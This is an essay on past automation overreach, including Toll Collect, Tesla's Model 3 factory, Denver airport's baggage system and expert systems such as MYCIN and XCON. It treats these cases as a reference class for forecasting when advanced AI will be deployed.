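# Past automation overreach as a reference class for forecasting advanced AI deployment

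## Automation overreach and forecasting from past cases

Automation is the use of machines or software for work that people would otherwise do. Companies and governments have often failed to automate a factory, a profession or a mode of transport by the date they set. In the 1980s, General Motors' robot plants fell short, as did many expert systems, which were programs meant to reproduce a specialist's judgement from written rules. Self-driving cars came years later than their makers had promised. The question for forecasters is how much this history should change their predictions about advanced AI.

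Some of those forecasts now give very short timelines. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. This is roughly the point at which an AI company would rather do its research with AI alone than with the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. On the same day, 10 November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argued that the speed of human and organisational change will limit the transformation of society more than progress in capabilities will. The question is when AI will become transformative, meaning that its effect on the economy and society compares with that of the industrial revolution. Past automation is evidence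 on that question, but the cases need sorting first, because a robot plant that opened two years late supports a different conclusion from one that never worked.

### What counts as overreach

An automation programme overreaches when its sponsors set a dated or measurable goal and miss it, because the work runs late, because they cut it back or because they abandon it. Anyone who wants to apply this test to a case has to write down the goal in the sponsors' own words, the date or quantity they attached to it, and the outcome. A company that promises only to "reinvent the office" cannot overreach in this sense, however inflated the promise, since nobody could say when it had failed. The outcome takes one of four codes:

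- **Late**: the deadline has passed, the goal is still unmet, and work continues.
- **Cut back**: the sponsors settled for a smaller goal.
- **Abandoned**: the sponsors stopped.
- **Achieved later**: the programme met its original goal after the deadline.

A case's outcome code can depend on the year it is assigned. Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009), in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, describe Toll Collect, a consortium that was due to start tolling heavy trucks on German motorways in January 2003. Its developers had been too optimistic about the software. A year after the deadline, the government was losing €156 million a month in tolls, politicians wanted prosecutions, and the transport minister cancelled the contract and gave the consortium two months to produce a better plan. Tolling began in 2005. An observer in early 2004 would have coded the project as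 "late" and might well have predicted "abandoned", but from 2005 the correct code is "achieved later".

Missed deadlines help forecast when a technology will arrive, while cases where it never arrived help forecast whether it will. When a project is late and still unfinished, its final duration is unknown, except that it exceeds the time spent so far. Leaving such cases out makes past delays look shorter than they were, and counting them as permanent failures makes the record look too bleak.

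Cutbacks are easier to miss because the project still opens. Flyvbjerg and colleagues report the results of a RAND Corporation study of 44 "pioneer" chemical process plants owned by firms such as 3M and du Pont. A year after start-up, about half the plants produced less than 75 percent of what their designers had intended, and a quarter produced less than 50 percent. The owners of many plants in that bottom quarter permanently lowered their expectations. Someone who looked only at opening dates would have counted some of these plants as successes.

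### The planning fallacy

Experienced people keep setting dates that they then miss. The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) named this tendency the planning fallacy in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the American defence research agency. They observed that scientists and writers underestimate how long a project will take even when they have plenty of experience of their own late projects, and that engineers do the same when they estimate repairs to power stations. Wishful thinking explains only part of this, because the error often occurs even where people face a penalty for estimating too low.

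In their explanation, a planner thinks through the parts of a job and adds up the times. But a building is finished on schedule only if the materials arrive, the workers don't strike and the weather holds. Each disturbance is unlikely, but the chance of at least one can be large. With ten independent hazards, each with a one in twenty chance of occurring, it is about 40 percent. People are poor at judging this combined chance. They may add a margin for delays, but the new estimate is usually still too close to the original one.

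Some of the best-known evidence comes from student theses. Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked psychology students for realistic predictions of when they would finish their honours theses. Seventy percent took longer than they had predicted, even though they were asked late in the year, when they should have known what most of the work involved. An episode of the podcast Freakonomics with Buehler as a guest gives the average prediction as 33.9 days and the average time taken as 55.5. Writing a thesis is very different from automating a factory, but the experiment shows that people can underestimate how long work will take even when it involves neither new technology nor a large organisation.

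### The inside view and the outside view

Kahneman had seen the same error at first hand. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, he recounts assembling a team in the 1970s to write a high-school curriculum on judgement and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. After about a year of Friday meetings, the team had a detailed syllabus, a couple of chapters and some trial lessons. Kahneman asked everyone to write down privately how long it would take to submit a finished draft of the textbook. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

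He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how other teams that had built a curriculum from scratch had fared from the same stage onwards. Fox said that about 40 percent of them had never finished. He could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He rated the present team's skills and resources as slightly below average. Minutes earlier, Fox's own estimate had been in line with the group's two-year consensus, because he had not connected the history he knew with the forecast.

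The team debated for a few minutes and carried on. It finished the book eight years later, but by then the ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and no school ever used it.

The team based its first estimates on the inside view, forecasting from the details of the case at hand, such as the number of chapters left and the pace so far. Fox based the second answer on the outside view, forecasting from the outcomes of past cases. Those cases form the reference class, which must be similar enough to the new case for their outcomes to inform the forecast. An outcome's base rate is how often it occurred in the class, and the base rate for never finishing was 40 percent.

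The story is only limited evidence for outside forecasts. Kahneman calls the accuracy of the outside forecast "surely a fluke" and concedes that Fox's informal survey fell short of scientific standards. Fox drew the reference class from memory, and he may have been more likely to recall teams with dramatic histories. The general argument requires only that a well-chosen class show roughly where the answer lies, and sometimes that the inside forecast is far off.

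### Forecasting from a reference class

Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, turned the idea into a three-step procedure. Fox had in effect followed all three steps in a few minutes.

1. Choose a reference class of similar past projects. Fox took teams that had written a new curriculum, each at the stage Kahneman's team had reached.
2. Establish how outcomes were distributed across the class. Four in ten never finished, and the rest took seven to ten years.
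3. Place the new case in that distribution. The team was a little weaker than average, so its prospects were a little worse than the class as a whole.

In 2004 the British government adopted reference class forecasting for appraising large transport projects. The size of the correction depends on which class a planner chooses. In the figures Flyvbjerg collected, costs exceeded forecasts by an average of 44.7 percent for rail projects, 33.8 percent for bridges and tunnels, and 20.4 percent for roads. A planner estimating the cost of a railway tunnel would therefore make a larger correction by classing it as a rail project than by classing it as a tunnel. Planners have to balance making the class broad enough to yield meaningful statistics against keeping it narrow enough for the comparison to hold.

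Choosing a reference class is even harder for advanced AI, which could be grouped with factory robots, office software or electricity. Kahneman and Tversky suggested a partial solution for novel products, which is to compare a different quantity. The costs of a chemical plant and an aircraft have little in common, but the percentages by which they exceeded their budgets can be compared, because overruns reflect how realistic the planners were, and planners in different industries make similar mistakes. Schedule overruns can be compared in the same way, so a robot plant and a software project can share a class even though one takes far longer than the other.

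Flyvbjerg grants that the outside view may miss outcomes with no precedent, and that the right reference class is hard to find for unfamiliar technologies. Kahneman and Tversky give the date of an effective cure for leukaemia as an example of a question with almost no relevant record. A forecaster who expects AI to take over AI research will say the same of the deployment of advanced AI.

Kahneman and Tversky answered a version of that objection. A fallible forecaster who is willing to predict exceptional outcomes will catch a few real ones but wrongly declare many ordinary cases exceptional. Over many forecasts, the errors outweigh the successes. This argument has less force when there is only one forecast to make and the stakes are high. Their own procedure also never discards the inside view. It combines it with the outside view, and gives it more weight the better inside estimates of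 this kind have predicted past outcomes.

### Capability dates, deployment lag and slip

People arguing over AI forecasts often conflate events that may happen years apart. In the RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is used in widely adopted products and workflows, and when it measurably affects society. They point out that a computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

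The capability date is when a system can first do a task under test conditions. Deployment is regular use of the system for real work, at a stated scale. The deployment lag is the time from the capability date to deployment. The slip factor measures the quality of a forecast by dividing the time something actually took by the time forecast for it.

Suppose a parcel company announces in 2020 that robots will sort parcels in half its depots by 2024. A robot first passes a sorting trial in 2022, and robots are at work in half the depots in 2028. The deployment lag is six years, from 2022 to 2028. The company forecast four years and took eight, so the slip factor is two. If it had announced 2028 instead, the slip factor would have been one but the lag would still have been six years, so a long lag is not a sign of overreach if everyone expected it.

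The average thesis in Buehler's experiment had a slip factor of about 1.6, and Kahneman's textbook had one of about four. The textbook was finished but never used, so it has no deployment lag to measure.

Sarma and colleagues cite research finding that sector-wide productivity gains in American manufacturing came two to four decades after electricity was first adopted. That gap includes the time manufacturers took to spread and reorganise around the technology, but not the time from a working dynamo to the first electric factory. Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that AI will have similar lags, because software reaches users almost at once over the internet, ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, and capable systems might help with their own deployment. The ChatGPT figure shows that people can start using an AI product quickly, but it is weaker evidence about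 how quickly a hospital or an insurer can rebuild its work around one.

Slip factors can mislead because the original estimate in the denominator may have been deliberately optimistic. Flyvbjerg distinguishes optimism bias, in which planners deceive themselves, from strategic misrepresentation, in which they knowingly promise too much to win approval or money. The Sydney Opera House cost 102 million Australian dollars against a published budget of seven million. Kim Utzon, the architect's son, said that the published figure was political, about an eighth of the real budget, and that the true overrun was therefore closer to 100 percent than 1,400 percent. Dates that a company announces to investors may have the same defect. A slip factor calculated from such dates partly reflects deliberate overpromising, so it should not be applied in full to a forecaster with nothing to sell.

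Slip is also provisional until the predicted event happens. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario of rapid AI progress and found the quantitative measures moving at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. If those rates held to the end, the slip factors would be roughly 1.5 and 1.3. But by November 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that another measure, how much AI was speeding up AI progress, was five months ahead of the scenario.

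### Shifting a forecast and widening it

A record of past misses can shift a forecast or widen it. Shifting a forecast moves its median earlier or later. For example, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that could replace a company's human software engineers from late 2029 to mid 2028. Widening a forecast spreads its probability over a longer range of dates, so an arrival well before or after the median would be less surprising.

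How a forecast for advanced AI deployment should change depends on the pattern of delays in past automation programmes. If every comparable programme had taken about twice as long as planned, a forecaster who plans in the same way should move the date later but would have little reason to become less sure of it. If some had finished on time and others had taken five times as long, the middle of the forecast might hardly move, but a narrow range of dates would be hard to defend. If some had never finished, the forecaster should also set aside some probability that deployment never happens, because moving the date later doesn't account for that possibility.

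Kahneman and Tversky recommended both moving the best guess towards the average of the reference class and widening the range towards that of the class. They argued for widening because tests had shown that people's ranges were too narrow. When people gave ranges that they were 98 percent sure contained the true value, it should have fallen outside about 2 percent of the time, but it typically did so more than 25 percent of the time. Urging people to widen their ranges did little good because nobody could tell how far to widen them, and the spread of past outcomes gives forecasters a width to use.

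Sometimes a forecast should be left unchanged. A forecaster who has already allowed for delay would count it twice by correcting again. The record may also concern a different date from the one being forecast. The years that factories spent learning to use robots are evidence about when AI will be deployed, while the 2027 forecast by Lifland and colleagues is about when a capability will exist. The causes of past delays may also no longer apply. Outcome codes can't show whether they do, because a project that ran late for lack of working software gets the same code as one that ran late because its managers quarrelled.

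## Integration: why working machines fail when linked together

Integration is the job of making separate machines run as one system. It exposes faults that tests of individual machines miss, so a project can run late even when every machine in it works. Both Tesla's Model 3 factory and the baggage system at Denver's new airport ran into such faults. Tesla reached its production target six months late, and the Denver system never worked as intended.

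### How stoppages multiply

On a production line, each product passes through a row of stations, and each station does one job. A station's availability is the share of time in which it can work. If the line has no room to store unfinished products between stations, one broken station soon stops all the others. Those before it have nowhere to send their work, and those after it have nothing to work on. The line therefore runs only when every station is working. If the stations break down independently of one another, the line's availability *A* is the product of the stations' availabilities:

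*A* = *a*₁ × *a*₂ × … × *a*ₙ

If a line has 50 stations that each work 99 percent of the time, the whole line runs 0.99⁵⁰ of the time, or about 60 percent. Every supplier could deliver a machine that passes its acceptance test at 99 percent, and the factory would still lose two-fifths of its output. Making one station perfect would only raise the line's running time from 60.5 to 61.1 percent. If every station worked 99.9 percent of the time, the line would run about 95 percent of the time.

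The formula slightly underestimates how much of the time the line runs, because it allows stations to break down while the line is stopped. If they break down only while running, each 99 percent station causes one hour of stoppage for every 99 hours that the line runs. Fifty stations cause 50 hours, so the line runs for 99 hours out of every 149, or about 66 percent of the time. The formula also simplifies by treating failures as independent. MIT's *Manufacturing Systems Analysis Lectures 6-9* list uncorrelated failures among the usual assumptions. When several stations stop together for one reason, such as a power cut, the line loses less time than if they had stopped one after another.

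Linked machines can fail even when none of them breaks down, because one machine can pass on work that the next can't handle. *Tesla's problem* (Büchel and Floreano, IMD, 2018) points out that small physical discrepancies, such as worn flooring or a badly positioned part, can build up in a heavily automated factory until a component is not where it should be. A worker would still pick up a part that was a centimetre out of place, but a robot that follows fixed instructions may miss it, even though both the robot and the machine before it meet their specifications.

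### Buffers, bypasses and simpler products

A buffer is a store of unfinished work between two stations. When one station stops, the next can draw on the buffer between them, and the previous one can keep working until the buffer after it is full. Advanced-planning.eu's *Performance Analysis of Long Flow Lines with Finite Buffer Sizes by Decomposition* explains that with unlimited buffers, the slowest station alone determines the output. The line of 50 stations would then run at close to 99 percent of its full rate instead of 60 percent.

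Real buffers fill up and empty, so a real line falls somewhere between those two figures, but it is hard to work out where. In *Transfer Lines*, Gershwin (2010) calculates that a line of 20 machines, with room for ten parts in each buffer, has about 6 × 10²⁵ possible states, so engineers have to approximate. A planner may therefore know exactly how each machine performs and still not know what the line will produce.

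Buffers also cost money and take up floor space, and a faulty part can sit in one for hours before anyone notices. For these reasons Western manufacturers cut their buffers. Freiheit, Shpitalni and colleagues note in *Designing Productive Manufacturing Systems without Buffers* that the manufacturers' lines became less efficient as a result. *Productivity of Synchronized Serial Production Lines with Flexible Reserve Capacity* describes spare capacity as a way to reduce or eliminate buffers while keeping productivity high.

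The simplest spare capacity is a person who does the station's job while the machine is down. Suppose each station is available 99 percent of the time and workers can cover nine out of ten stoppages. Each station's effective availability rises to 99.9 percent, and the line's rises from 60 to 95 percent. But this works only if the designers left room for someone to reach the work and the company has kept people who know how to do it.

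Designers can also shorten the line by simplifying the product. Tesla (2018) reported in its first-quarter shareholder letter that the Model 3's general assembly had fewer than 50 steps, about 70 percent fewer than on a conventional line, which implies roughly 165 steps for the conventional line. If every step were an automatic station with 99 percent availability and there were no buffers between them, the conventional line would run about 19 percent of the time and Tesla's about 60 percent. The simpler design therefore made the line much easier to automate, but Tesla still ran into trouble.

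### Tesla's Model 3

In its August 2017 shareholder letter, *TSLA Update Letter 2017 2Q*, Tesla said it was confident of making 5,000 Model 3s a week by the end of 2017 and planned to reach 10,000 a week at some point in 2018. It expected to build just over 1,500 in the third quarter of 2017, but built 260, followed by 2,425 in the fourth quarter (Korosec, 2018, *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Admits 'Humans Are Underrated'*).

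Tesla twice postponed its target date for making 5,000 cars a week. In the *TSLA Update Letter 2017 3Q* (2017), it moved the date to late in the first quarter of 2018 and reported that it had sent its best engineers to adjust the automated processes and the robots' programming. In the next letter, Tesla (2018) moved the date to the end of June. All three letters put the target roughly five months away, so by its own estimates Tesla got no closer to it in half a year.

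The cause of the delay also changed. For months the battery module line was the slowest part of the process. After Tesla had largely fixed that with semi-automated lines, the main general assembly line, GA3, where parts go into the painted body, threatened to hold back production. Its designers had planned for hundreds of robotic lifters to bring components to the line. In its letter for the second quarter of 2018, Tesla (2018) blamed the density of the line and the lifters' "relatively high downtime". One would expect this from the product formula, since the line was a long chain of machines with little slack.

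In one week at the end of March 2018, Tesla made 2,020 Model 3s, short of an interim target of 2,500. On 13 April its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that "excessive automation at Tesla was a mistake" and took the blame. He told CBS that the factory had had a "crazy complex network of conveyor belts" that did not work, "so we got rid of that whole thing". He also blamed the decision to put too much new technology into the car at once. Jenkins (2018) reported in *Tesla Model 3 Production Temporarily Suspended for a Second Time* that Tesla halted production days later for four or five days, its second halt since late February.

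Tesla brought in manual or semi-automated work on parts of the battery module line, part of the system that moved materials, and two steps of general assembly, and called these changes temporary. Stamping, welding and painting stayed highly automated. Some robots had been doing jobs of doubtful value. Jalopnik's *Tesla Q1 2018 Report* (2018) mentions "Fluffer Bot", which placed fibreglass mats on top of battery packs.

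During the second quarter the company also built another general assembly line, GA4, with a layout and processes similar to those it used for its older models. With both lines running, Tesla reached 5,000 Model 3s a week at the end of June 2018, six months after the original target date, and did so again several times in July. That rate was harder to sustain over a whole quarter. Tesla forecast 50,000 to 55,000 cars for the third quarter, an average of about 3,800 to 4,200 a week, and postponed its goal of 10,000 a week to 2019.

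In March, Max Warburton and Toni Sacconaghi, analysts at the brokerage Sanford C. Bernstein, had warned against using so many robots in final assembly. Gardner Business Media's *Tesla Dials Back on Factory Automation* quotes Bernstein as calling automated final assembly "a fallacy". The analysts pointed out that Fiat, Volkswagen and General Motors had all tried it and failed. In a passage preserved by the AI Incident Database, they wrote that robots tighten bolts with consistent force but don't notice when a thread isn't straight. They recommended stabilizing the process before automating it, since a company that automates first gets "automated errors".

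They cite cost to explain why carmakers usually leave this work to people. According to their note, a typical plant automates less than 5 percent of final-assembly tasks. If the work takes ten hours of labour per car, automating half of it saves five hours, or about $150 at $30 an hour. But if the company hires one robot engineer at $100 an hour for every five workers it removes, it loses two-thirds of that saving before paying for the robots. Torque News reports Bernstein's estimate that Tesla had spent about twice as much per unit of capacity as a traditional carmaker.

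The analysts had not seen the production line, and Warburton's claim that automation in final assembly "doesn't work" went further than the evidence. In August Tesla expected GA3 to reach 5,000 cars a week by itself "very soon". Musk also credited the improvement both to making some automated steps manual and to automating some manual ones, according to Greentech Media's *After Q2 Production Ramp-Up, Tesla Edges Toward Long-Term Profitability* (2018). Still, Tesla's own figures support the economic argument. Quality and production costs on GA4 were roughly equal to those on GA3, and general assembly made up only about 3 percent of the car's cost, excluding components, so Tesla had risked its launch date on the part of the factory where automation could save the least.

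### Denver's baggage system

Denver's planners wanted carts on rails to carry every bag, including those of passengers changing planes, between check-in desks, aircraft and baggage reclaim. The farthest concourse was about a mile from the terminal, and bags were to reach the aircraft within 20 minutes. The system had over 17 miles of track, 4,000 carts, 5,000 electric motors and more than 150 computers and related machines, according to *New Denver Airport* (1994), a report by the US General Accounting Office.

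The city decided on this system late. GAO's *Denver International Airport* (1995) reports that in April 1990 one consultant doubted there was time to build an airport-wide system before the planned opening in October 1993. In August a second consultant advised against it, and the city chose ordinary tugs and carts. Two airlines then began designing their own systems. In July 1991 the city reversed its decision. Its aviation director wanted one system for the whole airport, and baggage experts at two airlines had given assurances that it could be ready on time.

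By then the builders had started on the airport. BAE Automated Systems, the contractor, had to fit the track into buildings and tunnels whose designers had made only general allowances for it. Calleam Consulting's *Case Study* (2008) describes how the resulting sharp turns put extra strain on the equipment. BAE signed the final $195.6 million contract in May 1992, 17 months before the planned opening. Munich's much simpler system had taken two years to build and had then run day and night for six months before that airport opened. Denver also kept changing its order, moving baggage carousels and adding conveyors. In May 1993, with five months left, a city engineer found that BAE had not yet begun writing the software for a key system that would route the carts.

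Even without these pressures, the design would have been very hard to run. *The baggage system at Denver* (de Neufville, 1994), an engineering analysis written before the airport opened, traces the difficulty to the supply of empty carts. Each bag needed its own cart, so a conveyor could move forward only when an empty cart arrived, and that cart first had to deliver its previous bag and travel back through the network. This created a cascade of more than a hundred queues feeding one another. Sending the right number of empty carts to each loading point is called line balancing. If too many went to one concourse, bags piled up at another, even though every motor and cart was working.

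Denver's baggage system was also supposed to work at close to full capacity, where queues grow fastest. In the simplest textbook queue, with a single server and random arrival and service times, the average time a job spends in the system is the service time divided by the share of capacity left idle. A one-minute job takes two minutes at half load, ten at 90 percent and twenty at 95 percent. No formula this simple covers a hundred connected queues, but they also have little margin near full load. Demand in Denver also changed with the season, the hour, the aircraft and the number of passengers carrying skis. De Neufville thought there might be over a thousand realistic patterns of demand, and the schedule ruled out extensive simulation or physical testing of the full design.

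The early tests covered small pieces of the system. In January 1994, BAE sent 32 bags around a simple circuit and temporarily lost one, according to Westword's *Crash and Carry*. Motors burned out in a second test, and a third ended in a jam. The first large-scale test, in February 1994, produced major failures four months after the airport was due to open.

Some of these were failures of communication between parts. GAO describes a photocell that could not detect a pile of jammed bags, so the conveyor kept unloading more bags onto the pile. After one jam, the computers lost track of which carts were full, so when the system restarted, it loaded bags into full carts. The bags fell onto the track and jammed more carts. Stoppages that cause further stoppages are worse than the independent breakdowns in the product formula.

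The city postponed the opening four times. It had no manual system to fall back on, and the designers had not included access roads for baggage tugs between check-in and the aircraft. In the summer of 1994 the city decided to build a conventional system of conveyors, tugs and carts. To install it, workers had to cut through terminal walls and convert part of a parking garage. The estimated price of the conventional system rose from $51 million to $63 million. Modifying the automated system, which included cutting the rate on each line from 65 bags a minute to 30, would cost about $35 million more.

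The airport opened on 28 February 1995, 16 months late. The automated system carried only United Airlines' outbound and odd-sized bags. GAO put the total cost of the delay to the airport and airlines at about $360 million, including the two sets of baggage works. The city hoped to extend the system, but The New York Times' *Denver Airport Saw the Future. It Didn't Work* (2005) reports that it never worked for incoming flights and no other airline used it. United gave it up in 2005 to save $1 million a month in maintenance. By then, its manager said, baggage handlers were making fewer errors than the computer.

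### What decided the length of each delay

Tesla could meet its main goal using human workers, because it had promised a number of cars per week and customers did not care whether a robot or a worker had fitted the seats. Denver had promised an automated system, so each conveyor it replaced with a tug took it further from its goal. Under the outcome codes for overreach, Tesla's production target counts as "achieved later" and its plan for the assembly line as "cut back". Denver's airport also counts as "achieved later", while its baggage system went from "late" to "cut back" and finally to "abandoned".

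Tesla could also copy a manual method from its older models, and it could change one part of the factory while the rest kept running. It counted its output every week, so it soon knew whether a change had helped. In Denver, all the carts shared one network, so BAE could not learn how the whole system behaved until nearly all of it was in place. By then the city was paying for an empty airport.

Yet once each organisation turned to a conventional method, it moved at a similar speed. Tesla built GA4 and reached its target within about three months. Denver took about seven months from choosing the fallback to opening the airport, even though it had to alter the buildings. They differed more in how long they took to change course. Denver chose the fallback nine months after its original opening date, while Tesla was replacing robots with people within about four months of missing its first deadline.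 When people can do the work, the delay is roughly the time managers take to give up on full automation plus the time to set up the alternative. The first part depends on managers' willingness to admit a mistake, which engineering estimates leave out.

Tesla and Denver overran their schedules by similar ratios. In August 2017, Tesla forecast that it would reach its output goal in five months. It took nearly eleven, about 2.2 times as long as planned. Denver allowed 27 months from its decision in July 1991 and took 43, which is 1.6 times as long as planned, or 1.9 times measured from the final contract. These two cases are famous because they went wrong, so they can't show how often integration causes delays of this size.

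Ten years of repairs did not produce the fully automated baggage system in Denver's original design, so the case sets no upper limit on how long full automation can be delayed. A forecaster who had doubled the schedule would still have been wrong. Among other things, the system lacked a good method of control. *An integrated model predictive scheme for baggage-handling systems* (Zeinaly, De Schutter and Hellendoorn, 2015) proposed a computationally efficient way to handle routing, line balancing and empty carts together. It appeared 20 years after the airport opened and ten years after United had gone back to tugs and carts.

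## Tacit knowledge: what experts know but cannot write down

Assembly workers adjust to a misplaced part without thinking about it. An engineer who wants a robot to do the same has to specify what the workers do, and they may not be much help because their know-how is tacit, meaning that they use it but cannot fully state it. An automation project can therefore fail even when the machines are well integrated, because the designers never learned everything the job involved.

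### Polanyi's paradox

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist keeps her balance by coordinating many small movements, but she may not know how she does it, or may be wrong about it. Polanyi thought this was because skilled people attend to the whole performance and only rely on its parts. If they focus on the parts, the performance suffers, as when a batter looks at the bat instead of the ball. Experts therefore have trouble observing what they are doing while they work.

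Polanyi thought the same was true of judgement. Textbooks teach medical students the symptoms of each disease, but he considered this knowledge useless until a student had learned to apply it at the bedside. He also described experiments in which psychologists briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects came to anticipate the shocks, but when asked which syllables had led to one, they picked the wrong ones. This result is a concern for anyone who plans to automate a job by interviewing the people who do it, because an expert's explanation may be mistaken as well as incomplete.

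Polanyi accepted that some tacit knowledge can be made explicit. He thought motion studies could identify some of the movements in a skill, but that they always left something out, because a learner who has mastered the individual movements still has to discover how to combine them.

The economist David Autor applied the idea to employment in a 2014 paper, *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*. A conventional program needs explicit instructions, so computers took over work whose steps people could write down, such as bookkeeping and repetitive production, much of it in middle-wage jobs. Computers made less progress with professional work that calls for judgement and persuasion, or with manual work such as cleaning, in which people constantly adapt to their surroundings. Autor gives the example of breaking an egg over the edge of a bowl, which is easy for people but very hard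 to program. But the fact that people still do a task does not prove that it depends on tacit knowledge. Bernstein's analysts, for example, attributed the lack of robots in final assembly partly to cost.

Autor described two ways around the paradox. Engineers can simplify a machine's surroundings so that it needs less know-how, or they can let it learn from examples. Most builders of expert systems in the 1970s and 1980s instead asked experts to explain what they knew.

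### How an expert system works

A team building an expert system typically went through five steps:

1. **Interviews.** A programmer called a knowledge engineer asked a specialist to talk through past cases and explain each decision.
2. **Rules.** The engineer turned the answers into if-then statements. One rule in MYCIN, a medical system, stated that if an organism was gram-positive, round and grew in chains, there was suggestive evidence (0.7) that it was a streptococcus.
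3. **Inference.** A general program called an inference engine applied the rules to the facts of a case. It could work forwards from the facts to whatever followed from them, or backwards from a possible conclusion to the facts that would support it.
4. **Testing.** The team ran the system on more cases, and specialists criticised the results.
5. **Maintenance.** Engineers added and changed rules as errors came to light or the subject itself changed.

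The inference engine contained no knowledge of medicine or any other subject, so a team could reuse it with new rules. Japan's Fifth Generation project, launched in 1982, even set out to build computers designed for logical inference, but people still had to supply the rules.

The 0.7 in the streptococcus rule is a certainty factor, MYCIN's measure of how strongly the evidence supported a conclusion. If two rules supported the same conclusion with positive factors *x* and *y*, the engine combined them as *x* + *y*(1 − *x*). Factors of 0.7 and 0.4 gave 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 0.82. The total rose toward 1 as more rules agreed, but never exceeded it. The specialists had to supply the certainty factors too, although few doctors quantify their hunches to one decimal place.

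### A missing exception

Suppose a cold store wants to automate its decisions about whether to accept deliveries of frozen fish. An inspector with twenty years' experience explains how she decides, and a knowledge engineer writes four rules:

- **Rule 1:** If the air in the truck is warmer than −15 °C, the cooling has failed.
- **Rule 2:** If the cooling has failed and the journey took more than two hours, the fish may have thawed.
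- **Rule 3:** If the fish may have thawed, reject the load.
- **Rule 4:** If no other rule rejects the load, accept it.

A truck arrives after five hours on the road, and the air inside is at −9 °C. By Rule 1 the cooling has failed, by Rule 2 the fish may have thawed, and by Rule 3 the store rejects the load. But the driver had opened the doors ten minutes earlier for another delivery, which let in warm air. The fish is still frozen solid, and the inspector would have accepted it. She never mentioned the doors because she disregards the thermometer in such cases without noticing.

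When the engineer shows her the mistake, she can explain it immediately. He adds a condition to Rule 1, so that it applies only if the doors have been shut for the past 30 minutes. This corrects the wasteful error with that truck. A week later, another truck arrives after eight hours with a broken cooling unit, and its driver has also just opened the doors. Because of the new condition, Rule 1 doesn't apply, so neither do Rules 2 and 3, and the store makes the dangerous error of accepting thawed fish under Rule 4.

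He asks the inspector what she does when she can't trust the thermometer. She knocks on a box and listens. She would recognise the sound of a thawed box but cannot describe it, even when asked directly, so another interview won't help. This differs from the exception about the doors, which she could state once a failure reminded her of it.

More testing would have caught the first error, and perhaps the second, but only if somebody had thought to include those situations. A system that takes in 20 yes-or-no facts can face 2²⁰ combinations, or just over a million. Most may never occur, but the engineer doesn't know in advance which ones will matter.

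### The knowledge engineering bottleneck

Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist and leading promoter of expert systems, described knowledge acquisition as the field's bottleneck as early as 1977. Engineers gathered knowledge by interviewing specialists, and faster computers did not speed up the interviews. Peter Jackson's textbook *Introduction to Expert Systems* gives a typical yield of two to five rules a day. At that rate, one engineer would need 600 to 1,500 working days, or roughly two and a half to six years, to collect 3,000 rules. Hiring more engineers helped only to a limited extent, because they all needed time with the same few specialists, whom the employer could least spare from their normal work.

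Tacit knowledge was only one reason for the bottleneck. Specialists also disagreed with one another, and their knowledge went out of date. MYCIN and XCON, two of the best-documented expert systems, show how much these other problems mattered.

### MYCIN

Edward Shortliffe and colleagues developed MYCIN at Stanford in the 1970s to recommend antibiotics for serious infections. It eventually had about 500 rules. In 1979 Victor Yu and colleagues published an evaluation of it in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. They took ten cases of meningitis and collected ten treatment plans for each: MYCIN's, the one the patient had received, and those of five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student. Eight outside specialists rated the plans without knowing which came from a computer.

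The raters found MYCIN's plans acceptable in 65 percent of their 80 judgements. The five faculty specialists scored between 42.5 and 62.5 percent, and the student scored 30 percent. The study shows that a few hundred written rules could match specialists on a difficult medical decision, but MYCIN's lead over the best specialist was two judgements out of 80, too small to show that it was better. It also shows how much the specialists disagreed, since none of the ten sets of plans was judged acceptable two-thirds of the time.

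MYCIN would probably have done much worse if choosing an antibiotic had depended heavily on knowledge that nobody could state. But it worked from findings that doctors had already made, so the evaluation did not test whether it could examine a patient, notice what was unusual and decide what to record. Polanyi thought students could learn that part of diagnosis only at the bedside.

Doctors never used MYCIN in routine care, mostly for reasons unrelated to tacit knowledge. A consultation could take half an hour or more because the doctor had to type answers to a long series of questions. Few hospitals had enough computing power to run the program, it covered only some infections, and nobody had settled who would be responsible for a bad recommendation. PUFF, a system built with MYCIN's inference engine, did enter regular use at a San Francisco hospital. It interpreted lung tests, so it could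 work from measurements the laboratory already took.

MYCIN had shown its capability in tests by 1979 but was never deployed, so it is a warning against inferring deployment from test results. It doesn't count as automation overreach, because it was a university research project without a launch date.

### XCON

Digital Equipment Corporation let customers choose the parts of their computers from a long catalogue. For each order, a technician had to check that the parts would work together, add any missing cables and decide where everything went in the cabinets. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University began writing R1, a program for this work, in 1978. Digital, which called it XCON, started using it in 1980.

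The first version had about 250 rules. Digital's specialists then pointed out mistakes in its configurations, and the number of rules roughly tripled within a year. As in the cold store, the specialists found it easier to correct a wrong answer than to state the right rule in advance.

By 1986 XCON had processed about 80,000 orders and configured 95 to 98 percent of them correctly. Estimates of its savings for Digital start at about $25 million a year. In 1989 Virginia Barker and Dennis O'Connor, who worked at the company, estimated that XCON and its sister programs together had a net return of over $40 million a year. A company's estimate of its own success deserves some caution, but Digital relied on the system for years and kept paying to extend it.

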